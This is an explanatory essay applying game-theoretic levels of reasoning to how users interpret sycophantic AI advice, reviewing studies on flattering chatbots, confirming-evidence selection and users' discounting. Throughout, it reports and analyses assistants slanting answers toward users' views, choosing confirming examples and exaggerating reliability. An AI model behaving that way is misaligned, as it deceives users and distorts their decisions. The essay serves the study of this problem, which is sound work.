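# How Many Levels of Strategic Reasoning Users Apply to AI Advice, and Whether They Are Enough

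## Levels of reasoning and advice from a source with a motive

Sycophancy is an AI assistant's tendency to shift what it says toward the user's stated view, beyond what its evidence warrants. People have always taken advice from sources with a slant, such as salesmen and stock analysts, and someone who sees the slant can allow for it. How well she does so depends on how many steps she thinks through: what the adviser wants, what the adviser expects her to make of the advice, and so on. Game theorists have measured these steps in the laboratory since the 1990s, and their results give a first estimate of how many steps ordinary users of AI assistants are likely to take.

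*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) opens with two conversations about intermittent fasting. One user asks an assistant about the evidence and adds that, as far as she knows, there is a lot of science behind it. The assistant agrees that the evidence is encouraging and mentions benefits for weight and metabolic markers. Another user asks the same question but suspects that fasting is a fad with no benefits beyond those of ordinary dieting. The assistant tells her she is right to be skeptical, since comparisons with ordinary calorie restriction show no clear advantage. Both replies could be accurate, because fasting may well help people and still work no better than other diets. The assistant slanted each reply by choosing which comparison to present, and neither user sees the other's conversation.

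Take the hopeful user and attach some invented numbers. Suppose an impartial assistant would rate the evidence for fasting at 4 out of 10, and this one tells her 6. The slant, β for short, is 2 points. She could read the reply in any of these ways:

- A credulous user (level 0) reads the advice as if it came from an impartial source. She concludes 6.
- A discounting user (level 1) expects the assistant to flatter credulous users and corrects for it. She takes off β and concludes 4.
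- An anticipating user (level 2) expects the assistant to have allowed for discounting, by adding a second helping of β so that the corrected figure would still please her. She takes off 2β and concludes 2.

In general, a user at level k who reads a rating of m concludes m − kβ. Deeper reasoning is not always better. The anticipating user here is as far from the truth as the credulous one, but in the opposite direction, because she corrected for a maneuver the assistant never made.

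### Where the slant comes from

Cheng and Reshidi define sycophancy precisely by comparing the assistant's answer with its own best estimate. An answer is sycophantic if it is closer to the user's prior belief than that estimate is, and exaggerated if it is farther away. An assistant that agrees with a user who happens to be right is therefore not necessarily sycophantic, and an honest assistant can still be wrong. The definition covers the substance of an answer but not flattery in its tone.

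The usual explanation of sycophancy is training on approval. Developers have raters choose the answer they prefer from a pair, then train the model to make answers of that kind more likely. Raters tend to prefer the answer that agrees with the user. Users' own reactions push training the same way. Cheng and Reshidi recount that in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model update and attributed its sycophancy partly to giving too much weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An assistant's "motive" is whatever its training rewarded, even if nobody intended the result.

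Cheng and Reshidi describe how an assistant's answers could become distorted without any reward for agreement. A company wants its assistant to look as reliable on, say, tax questions as on the mathematics it advertises. A reliable assistant gives bold answers because it relies more on its evidence than on what the user already thought. In their mathematical model, a company with a weaker assistant therefore does best to exaggerate, as long as users check every answer with the same probability. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often, bold answers become riskier for the company, and its best policy pulls at least some answers toward the user's view. The result is theoretical, with no test on real assistants. It suggests that users who habitually correct for an imagined slant toward their own view will make the error larger on topics where the assistant exaggerates.

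### The guessing game

The standard way to count steps of reasoning is a game that doesn't involve advice. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. To choose well, a player has to predict what the others will choose.

In the level-k model, a player at level k assumes that everyone else reasons at exactly one level lower. A level 0 player picks at random, without strategy, and so averages 50. A level 1 player expects that average and chooses two thirds of it, 33.3. A level 2 player expects everyone else to choose 33.3 and so chooses 22.2, and a level 3 player chooses 14.8. The general formula is 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches 0 as k increases. Everyone choosing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

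Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a variant in which a player believes that the others are spread over all the lower levels. She judges the relative proportions of players at those levels correctly but overlooks everyone at her own level or above. The model assumes that levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution with a single parameter τ, the average number of steps, so the share of players at level k is e^(−τ)τ^k/k!. The ratio of players at level k to players at level k−1 is τ/k, which falls as k rises, as one would expect if working memory is the constraint.

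Kader and Lee (2025) work through a case with τ = 1.5 in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*. A level 2 player thinks that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and chooses two thirds of that, 26.7. A level 3 player uses the same arithmetic to expect an average of 35.9 and chooses 23.9.

| Level | Choice, level-k model | Choice, cognitive hierarchy (τ = 1.5) | Share of players (τ = 1.5) |
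|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average | 22% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 13% |

### What people choose

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the two-thirds game with 67 students in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of about $13 a round. The average first choice was 36.7, and nobody chose 0. Across this and two other versions of the game, with targets of one half and four thirds of the average, only 6 to 10 percent of choices were at level 3 or higher. In the versions with targets below the average, close to half were near level 1 or level 2. The winning number in the two-thirds game would have been about 25, so a level 2 choice was nearly the best possible, and a player who chose the equilibrium of 0 would have lost.

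The groups played four rounds and saw the results after each. The numbers they chose fell, but Nagel found no sign that they were reasoning more deeply. Counted from the previous round's average, the most common depth stayed at two steps. The students had learned what numbers the others were choosing. This modest kind of learning requires feedback, which users of an assistant seldom get, because nobody shows them afterwards what the impartial answer was.

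*One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compares student results with those from contests in the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, which together drew about 7,900 entries. It also includes choices from game theorists and other economists. The first five columns of figures below give the paper's estimates of the percentage of players in each group who reasoned at each level. The next column converts each group's average choice into steps down from 50, using the conversion from *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024). The last column gives Camerer and colleagues' estimate of τ for largely the same people.

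| Group | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium | Steps from average choice | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory subjects | 34 | 38 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 0.87 | 1.1 |
| Newspaper readers | 27 | 11 | 23 | 12 | 27 | 1.91 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 11 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 55 | 2.63 | 3.7 |

The two right-hand columns use different units. A step in the cognitive hierarchy moves a player a shorter distance because she still expects some players to choose at random, so she needs more steps to reach the same number. The figure of 2.63 also describes few of the theorists, since over half chose at or near 0 and the rest chose well above 0.

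The newspaper readers are probably not the group most like users of an AI assistant. They had a week or two to think, they entered because the puzzle appealed to them, and a few ran trial contests among friends before sending in a number. Among less specialized groups, Camerer and colleagues report a τ of 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds and 1.6 for American high school students, compared with 2.8 for portfolio managers. Across 60 estimates from other kinds of games, the median was 1.55, with the middle half between about 1 and 2.2, and they recommend 1.5 as a working figure for untested games. At that figure, more than half of all players take one step or none. Signaling games, where a player has to work out what another's signal reveals, are much closer to advice than the guessing game is, and Camerer and colleagues mention that τ was below 1 in those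 games. This is weak evidence, though, because the data were unpublished and the paper mentions them only in passing.

A person's measured level of reasoning depends on both their ability and their beliefs about the other players. Nagel and colleagues read 50 comments from *Spektrum* readers who had reasoned to the equilibrium, and 29 of the 50 then chose a higher number, in most cases still below 10. A player who fully understands the game has good reason to choose a higher number if she doubts that the others understand it too. Any measurement of AI users will have the same ambiguity. Someone who accepts a flattering reply may be unable to think about the assistant's slant, or may be able to but believe that it has none.

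Kader and Lee had six language models play the guessing game 100 times each. The best of the models trained to reason step by step, OpenAI's o1 and a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoned more levels deep than human subjects typically do, and those models are already old. A user who worries that an assistant has slanted its advice to allow for her discounting is therefore worrying about something within an assistant's capacity. Whether training on approval ever produces such a slant is a separate question.

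### Level 0 when the game is advice

In an advice game, an informed sender (here the assistant) gives a message to an uninformed receiver (here the user), who then acts. Random play at level 0 would make the analysis useless, because a receiver one level up would ignore random messages. A sender who expects to be ignored has no reason to prefer one message to another, so the receiver at the next level learns nothing from her message either. No information passes at any level, and nobody is fooled. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game of this kind has one.

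The game theorist Vincent Crawford proposed in 2003 that the ladder start instead from a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes it. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, adopted his proposal for this reason, and their experiment found senders who always told the truth and receivers who always believed. In their game, the sender sees a number: 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The receiver wants to match it, and the sender wants the receiver to choose something higher by a fixed gap. If the gap is 2 and the number is 3, an honest sender reports 3. A sender who expects to be believed reports 5, and a receiver who anticipates this subtracts 2. A sender who anticipates the subtraction reports 7, and a receiver who anticipates that subtracts 4. This is the same ladder as in the fasting example, with the gap in place of β.

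In *Deceived while Rational?*, Crawford (2019) asks why costless talk would fool anyone when it comes from someone with different interests. His example is Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst who rated stocks from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell) and gave no internet stock a 4 or a 5 during the bubble of 1999 to 2001. He kept a favorable rating on one company while disparaging it privately to colleagues. Other things equal, both analyst and investor wanted the investor to do well, but the bank also wanted the company's business. In equilibrium, investors would know this and allow for it, so systematic deception could not happen. Starting from honesty and belief explains how it can, because some investors begin by believing the analyst. An assistant whose training rewarded both accuracy and approval is in a position somewhat like Blodget's.

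Crawford also describes a receiver who overthought. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the fleeing general Cao Cao must choose between two roads. His pursuer waits in ambush on one and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a trick, goes toward them, and walks into the ambush.

### Removing the slant and recovering the information

A user who corrects for the average slant removes the overall bias from her conclusions. It is harder to recover the information, which is what an impartial assistant would have said. If the assistant adds exactly 2 points to every rating, subtracting 2 achieves both. But if it adds nothing to half its ratings and 4 points to the other half, and she can't tell which are which, each rating is still off by 2 points after she subtracts 2, even though her errors average to zero.

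Sometimes a message carries too little information for even a perfect reasoner to recover the truth. Cai and Wang calculate how much information the sender can convey in their game when both sides reason perfectly. With a gap of 1.2, the sender gives one message for the numbers 1 and 3 and another for 5, 7 and 9. The receiver responds with the average of each set, 2 or 7, so her choices are unbiased, but she never learns the exact number. With a gap of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the messages carry no information. She chooses 5 whatever she hears, which is also right on average. Similarly, if an assistant told every hopeful user that the evidence on fasting was promising, whatever the studies had found, users could not work out the findings from its answer, however carefully they reasoned about its motives.

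Researchers and their evidence point to three different accounts of how users treat AI advice. In the first, users take the advice at face value, so its slant carries over into their conclusions. In the second, users correct for sycophancy on average, so the advice does little systematic harm to their choices even though the assistant is slanted. In the third, which rests largely on simulated users, even someone who reasons carefully about an assistant's motives can end up confident of something false.

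## The view that users take AI advice at face value

Users may be at level 0 toward an assistant simply because they believe it has no side to take, whatever level they would reach against a human opponent. Players in the guessing game know that everyone else is trying to win, but someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister may not think of it as a player. One user told *The New York Times* in 2023 that a chatbot's responses came from "analysis and data, not human emotions". The Star's *Seeking a sounding board* (2026) quotes the remark to explain why people take personal disputes to chatbots.

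Research by Lu and colleagues (2025) also supports this view. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for conversational AI, reports their finding that people see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them.

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was only that the numbers increase. Most people proposed triples that fit the guess they already had. Someone who suspected "even numbers rising by 2" would try 8-10-12, learn that it obeyed the rule, and grow more confident in the wrong guess.

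Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave the choice of triples to an AI. They asked 557 people to discover a rule with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and this time the rule was that all three numbers are even. The game had three rounds. In each one the participant saw a triple, stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The first triple was always 2-4-6, so the AI supplied only two more. The method of choosing them varied between groups:

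| Group | How the AI chose the triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | To break the guess but obey the true rule (such as 2-8-14) | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | To fit both the guess and the true rule (such as 8-10-12) | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | No instructions about the choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

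A fifth group talked to an AI that was instructed to praise their thinking but had no instructions about the triples, and 11.8 percent of them found the rule. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and disconfirming groups could be due to chance, but the difference in confidence is far too large for that. In the random group, 16 percent of people left before giving a final rating, compared with 2 percent in the confirming group. That may exaggerate the random group's success a little, but hardly enough to explain a fivefold difference from the default group.

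The default group matters most for ordinary use, because its version of GPT-5.1 was not told to confirm users' guesses. Its users still gained about as much confidence as users of the version that was told to confirm them, and they were no better at finding the rule.

Batista and Griffiths argue that this could happen to a perfectly rational person. Their imaginary user has seen some data, d₀, and gives each possible rule h a probability, p(h | d₀). She picks one hypothesis, h\*, with those probabilities and tells the chatbot. The chatbot gives her a new example, d₁, and she updates by Bayes' rule:

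p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

The user gives more weight to rules that made the new example more likely. If the chatbot draws its examples from the true rule, she will eventually settle on the rule that predicts them best, which is the true one if she has thought of it. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its examples from h\*, the hypothesis she named. Her belief in each rule then does not change on average, across all the hypotheses she might have named and examples she might have received, so a population of such users gets no closer to the truth. But an individual who keeps to her hypothesis continues to see examples that fit it and becomes increasingly certain.

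Suppose, using invented numbers, that after seeing 2-4-6 a user gives "even numbers rising by 2" a probability of 80 percent and "any even numbers", the true rule, 20 percent. Suppose also that 10 triples fit the narrow rule and 1,000 fit the broad one. She names the narrow rule, and the chatbot replies with 8-10-12. If she thinks the chatbot drew this triple at random from those that fit whichever rule is true, it had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broad one. The triple is 100 times as likely under the narrow rule, so her confidence in that rule rises from 80 percent to 99.8 percent.

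Now suppose she knows that the chatbot picks triples to fit her guess. Then 8-10-12 had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing whichever rule is true, because every triple that fits the narrow rule also fits the broad one. The example doesn't help her distinguish between the rules, so she stays at 80 percent.

The Bayesian argument therefore assumes a credulous user, so it can't show that real users are credulous. Batista and Griffiths state that the user in their derivation is "unaware of this bias". She handles evidence perfectly but is still at level 0, because she never asks how the chatbot chose that evidence.

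The evidence about real people has to come from the experiment, but its discovery rates are little help. Even a user who saw through the confirming AI would fail to find the rule, because the AI's examples fit both the narrow rule and the broad one. The confidence ratings are more useful because a user who fully discounted the chosen examples would not have changed her rating. On average the ratings rose, so the participants as a group did not fully discount the examples.

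The size of their shortfall is harder to judge. A mixture of credulous and discounting people would also produce a rise in ratings, and ratings had limited room to rise because the groups all started with the same triple and the random group's first-round average must have been at least 56.8 to fall as much as it did. The game also gave people little reason to suspect that the triples depended on their guesses. A participant might know that chatbots flatter without imagining that one would do so by choosing numbers.

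### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from Cheng and Reshidi, found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. The team then ran three experiments on how such affirmation affects people in a dispute.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone who had posted on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In all four cases used, Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a version rewritten to agree with the Reddit users. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and rated how far they were in the right and how willing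 they were to make amends, for example by apologizing. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed either to support them or to disapprove.

The table gives the estimated effect of the supportive version compared with the critical one, in points on a 7-point scale, with the percentage change in brackets.

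| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (−28%) |
| Imagined conflict, adviser labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (−21%) |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

The effects are much smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than they could learn from a short post. They are still considerable for a single conversation. In their messages to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received support.

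Participants also preferred the adviser that supported them. They rated its replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and in the first and third experiments they were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. They trusted its competence 6 to 8 percent more and its integrity 6 to 9 percent more. A user who recognized the support as flattery would presumably trust the adviser's integrity less.

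In the second experiment, all the replies came from an AI, but the researchers told half the participants that another person had written them. Participants trusted the supposed human more and rated the same replies as better. Yet the label had no detectable effect on how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Cheng and colleagues conclude that skepticism toward AI did not protect people from sycophancy.

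Telling participants that a reply came from an AI does not tell them that it is slanted. Still, a participant who expected AI systems to flatter their users should have discounted the reply more when it was labeled as AI. Participants showed no such difference, which suggests that few expected flattery or that few acted on that expectation. The result is also consistent with participants discounting a flattering stranger and a flattering AI by the same amount.

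The researchers also asked how objective the adviser seemed, which comes closer to measuring depth of reasoning. Supportive replies had a larger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. This is what one would expect if some people took the advice at face value and others allowed for its slant, so it is also evidence against the idea that everyone is at level 0. However, participants could only judge the adviser after reading its reply, so some may have been persuaded first and called the adviser objective as a result.

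Participants' written reflections also offer some evidence for this view. The Science article reports that they frequently described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". But a count in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues found such comments in only 7 percent of reflections on the supportive AI and 8 percent of those on the critical one, a difference that could easily be chance. The few participants who made them were about as likely to credit the supportive AI with objectivity as the critical one, which is what level 0 users would do.

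### Who looks biased

The clearest evidence about perceived bias comes from political conversations. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot was instructed to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another's. It discussed gun control with a third group without special instructions, and a control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

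*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports figures from the paper showing that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased their certainty by 4.04. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Participants saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side.

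This is strong evidence that people don't recognize slant in their own favor. But it doesn't quite fit the definition of a credulous user, because someone at level 0 would read both chatbots as impartial. These participants seem to have treated their own opinion as neutral and judged bias by distance from it. Such a user knows that sources can be slanted but suspects the wrong one. She may be worse off than a consistently credulous user, who would at least consider criticism fairly.

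Her judgment may be reasonable. If she has good reason to be confident about gun control, she also has some reason to think better of a source that agrees with her. But a rating of "unbiased" is hard to interpret, because it mixes her opinion of the source with her opinion of the subject.

The questioning chatbot's results raise a further difficulty, because participants considered it highly biased and still moved toward its position, by almost as many points as the validating chatbot moved people the other way. The two shifts aren't strictly comparable, since someone whose attitude is already extreme has little room to become more extreme. Still, people can be influenced by a source they suspect of bias.

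In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of facts and validation. They gave 1,183 participants chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them and that either supplied facts about the topic or didn't. When the chatbots supplied facts, the agreeing one left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeing one did. When they supplied none, there was no such difference. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable. The result for facts fits the number game, where the AI also misled people by its choice of true examples. A user on guard against compliments could easily miss such a slant, since each fact she checks may be correct.

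### Why being moved does not prove credulity

Flattering advice can change people's minds even if they don't take it at face value. In the fasting example, the impartial rating of the evidence was 4 out of 10, and the sycophantic assistant told the hopeful user 6. Suppose researchers give half of these hopeful users that assistant and the other half a critical one that says 2. The users don't know which they have, so each subtracts whatever slant she expects from assistants in general. On average, those told 6 will still rate the evidence higher than those told 2.

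| User | Conclusion if told 6 | Conclusion if told 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous, subtracts 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Partly discounting, subtracts 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Discounting, subtracts 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If users subtract the same amount in both groups, the groups differ by 4 points whatever that amount is. An experiment that reports only this difference therefore cannot show how many steps the users took. Real users may adjust their correction to what they read. A user who discounted the flattering assistant correctly but took the critical one at its word would conclude 4 from the first and 2 from the second, and the researchers would still find that the flattering assistant had moved people.

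This applies directly to Cheng and colleagues' comparison of a supportive with a critical adviser. In their live experiment, the critical model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which slanted it in the other direction. Some of the measured effect may come from criticism that made people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a neutral AI as the comparison for this reason. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as implicit support, which suggests that some users find agreement even where an assistant has offered none.

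A comparison of two AI advisers also can't show whether people would have been better off without advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) make this criticism of Cheng and colleagues in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, and their own experiment includes people who received no advice. Rathje and colleagues did have a suitable control group, the people who talked about pets, and their validating chatbot moved attitudes relative to that group. But the uninstructed GPT-4o produced no significant increase in extremity. It may not have been very sycophantic about gun control, which is how Iyer interprets the result, or users may have allowed for whatever slant it had. The attitude data alone can't separate these explanations.

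The preference for sycophantic advisers also looks different when the comparison includes an ordinary assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no such instructions. Participants trusted the accuracy-first version less than the baseline, but they did not trust either sycophantic version significantly more. Users may therefore be penalizing disagreement rather than rewarding extra flattery. The baseline was already quite agreeable. On one benchmark, it sided with users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for the accuracy-first version and 89.5 percent for the strongly sycophantic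 one.

The same experiment gives some support to the face-value view. Users who discount sycophantic advice should trust the strongly sycophantic version less than the baseline, but Naveed and Fain found no significant drop in trust. With about 50 people per version, however, they could have missed a moderate difference. Which version people used also had no significant effect on how often they changed their opinions, though those who used the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those who used the baseline.

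### Noticing agreement and suspecting it

To discount an assistant's agreement, a user must notice it and then suspect that the assistant would have agreed anyway. People seem able to notice agreement. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers asked participants after a political conversation whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them, and most answered correctly. Participants were less accurate about chatbots that disagreed, possibly because those chatbots disagreed politely.

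There is less sign of the second part. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song et al., 2026) collected people's impressions of chatbots that reinforced their views, opposed them or gave a balanced account. Of the people who used the reinforcing chatbot, 76 percent described its answers as comprehensive and informative, compared with 63 percent for the balanced one. The groups were too small (the 76 percent is 13 people) for the difference to mean much, but most people evidently didn't find the one-sided chatbot's answers incomplete.

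Satisfaction and willingness to return are weak measures of depth of reasoning, because a person can recognize flattery and still enjoy it. General trust is only slightly better, since the human and AI labels changed trust without changing the advice's effect. Perceived objectivity is more relevant because it concerns the adviser's slant, although it is sensitive to whether the user agrees. Perceived intent to persuade, which Lu and colleagues examined, is closer still to the belief that separates level 0 from level 1. The most direct approach would be to ask the user what an impartial assistant would have told her. A credulous user would repeat the advice she had received, while a user who discounted it would give an answer further from her own view.

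Even a user who recognizes sycophancy may not correct for it. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* introduces a questionnaire that measures how sycophantic students think their AI tutor is. Students who saw more sycophancy tended to regulate their own learning less, and those who regulated it less tended to depend more on the AI. These are correlations, and heavy users may have had more opportunity to notice the sycophancy. But if noticing it were enough to make students wary, one would expect those who saw more of it to regulate their learning more and depend on the AI less.

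## The view that users correct for sycophancy on average

The best evidence that users correct for a chatbot's sycophancy comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who gave 1,510 American adults a series of decisions in March 2026, some with a chatbot's help and some without. The chatbot favored whatever the participant was already inclined to do, yet its advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings. The October 2026 version of their paper explains this with a model in which users expect sycophancy and correct for it.

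### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann took their 30 tasks from an earlier study, so they could not pick the ones most likely to produce a particular result. For example, participants divided $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, estimated a tax bill, or decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger. One task was a two-person version of the guessing game. Real money was at stake in 24 of the tasks, and each participant completed ten tasks chosen at random.

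Participants began each task by saying which way they were leaning, such as toward sending the stranger little or a substantial amount. In about a third of the tasks, they then decided without a conversation. In the others, they first talked for about three minutes to one of two chatbots, without knowing which. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and both received an opening message that stated the participant's leaning. The baseline chatbot imitated ordinary consumer assistants, with instructions to be friendly and concise. The more sycophantic one had an extra instruction to make participants feel confident about their leaning and their reasons for it.

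To measure the slant, the researchers listed 201 arguments that might come up, such as a job's pay or tedium. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, marked which of them the chatbot raised in each of about 10,000 conversations. Human raters who checked a sample agreed with Claude's marks 79 percent of the time and with each other's 73 percent of the time.

The main outcome was the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Advice causes divergence when it widens this gap by pushing people further the way they already leaned, and convergence when it brings the two groups closer together. Without a chatbot, the gap averaged 1.03 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's choices in each task were spread. The table shows how each chatbot changed the gap. The last row gives the same comparison for people's confidence that the right choice lay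 on one side or the other.

| | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of raising an argument if it favored the user's leaning | 29 points | 59 points |
| Share of arguments that supported the user | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Change in the gap in confidence | −0.07 | +0.12 |

The baseline chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap between the two sides, and people on both sides moved by similar amounts. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. So the extra sycophancy canceled the convergence but did not widen the gap.

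The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the effect was at least marginally significant in only 10. In one task, naming a price for two bags of coffee, the gap widened by a marginally significant amount. The overall convergence of 0.22 depends partly on three tasks with only two options, where any random change of answer moves people away from their initial leaning. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' certainty instead of their choices in those tasks, the convergence fell to 0.14, still clearly different from zero.

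Convergence alone would not show that the advice was good, because people could converge on a wrong answer. But on the seven tasks that had a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, so participants were evidently learning something from it.

These results surprised other researchers. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the outcome. Of these, 85 percent correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. The experts also predicted the effect of a sycophantic chatbot; 82 percent expected divergence, and only 10 percent expected convergence as large as the experiment found. Conlon and Schwardmann mentioned sycophancy before asking for predictions, which may have made the experts more pessimistic. Still, few of them expected sycophancy to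 be harmless in these tasks.

### Other assistants and other users

These results could be due to an unusually honest chatbot, so the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the other chatbot. The researchers found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. The comparison covers only first replies to short messages about economic decisions, so it doesn't show how the models behave late in a long conversation about someone's marriage.

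These participants did not want a more sycophantic assistant, although companies could build one if users did. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. Cheng and colleagues did find a preference for sycophancy, but they compared a sycophantic adviser with a critical one, so people may like about as much agreement as assistants already give them.

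The most suggestive evidence that users discount sycophantic advice is the difference between frequent and infrequent users. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.29 standard deviations among the 1,029 participants who used AI at least once a week, compared with 0.07 among the other 481. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that frequent users have learned how sycophantic assistants are and correct for it.

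### A model of users who subtract the expected slant

Their model has two users who disagree about some quantity, such as the right share of savings to put in stocks. One starts with a high estimate and the other with a low one, and g is the gap between the two estimates. The assistant forms an honest estimate, s, from its own evidence. It also knows which way each user leans, written as d = +1 for the high user and d = −1 for the low one.

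The assistant chooses its message, m, to make the following expression as large as possible:

−(m − s)² + 2βdm

The first part penalizes the assistant for straying from its honest estimate, and the second rewards it for leaning the user's way. The best message is the one at which a small change in m brings no further gain, so that −2(m − s) + 2βd = 0. This gives

m = s + βd

The assistant therefore adds β to its estimate for the high user and subtracts β for the low user. This means β, which measures how much the assistant values agreement, is also the size of the slant in its answer.

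A user can't see β in any particular conversation, but she may have an idea of how slanted assistants usually are. Call the slant she expects b. She removes it from the message, which leaves m − bd, and then takes a weighted average of the result and her own initial estimate, μ:

choice = (1 − w)μ + w(m − bd)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It is higher when she is unsure of her own estimate, and lower when the assistant's evidence is poor or its slant varies unpredictably.

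Both users' messages contain the same s, so it cancels when one choice is subtracted from the other. The new gap is (1 − w)g + 2w(β − b). Taking away the original gap gives the effect of the advice:

change in gap = w[2(β − b) − g]

If users expect the right amount of slant, b equals β and the change is −wg. This is negative however sycophantic the assistant is, so the advice always produces convergence. If the assistant is more sycophantic than users expect, β exceeds b and the convergence shrinks. The model reproduces both main results if users were used to something like the baseline chatbot and the other chatbot was more sycophantic than they expected. It also implies that users who underestimate the slant will converge less, which is how Conlon and Schwardmann explain the results for infrequent users.

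This discounting user removes the slant on average but doesn't always recover the information. She takes β as given, and the model omits any change the assistant might make to its slant in response to her correction.

### Convergence without discounting

Suppose w is 0.5, the users start at 1 and −1, the assistant's honest estimate is 0, and the slant is 0.5. The assistant then tells the high user 0.5 and the low user −0.5. The table shows the result for pairs of users who expect different amounts of slant. The anticipating users subtract twice the true slant, as in the fasting example.

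| Users | Slant they expect | Advice after correction | Final choices | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.75 and −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Discounting | 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 | −1 |
| Anticipating | 1 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and −0.25 | −1.5 |

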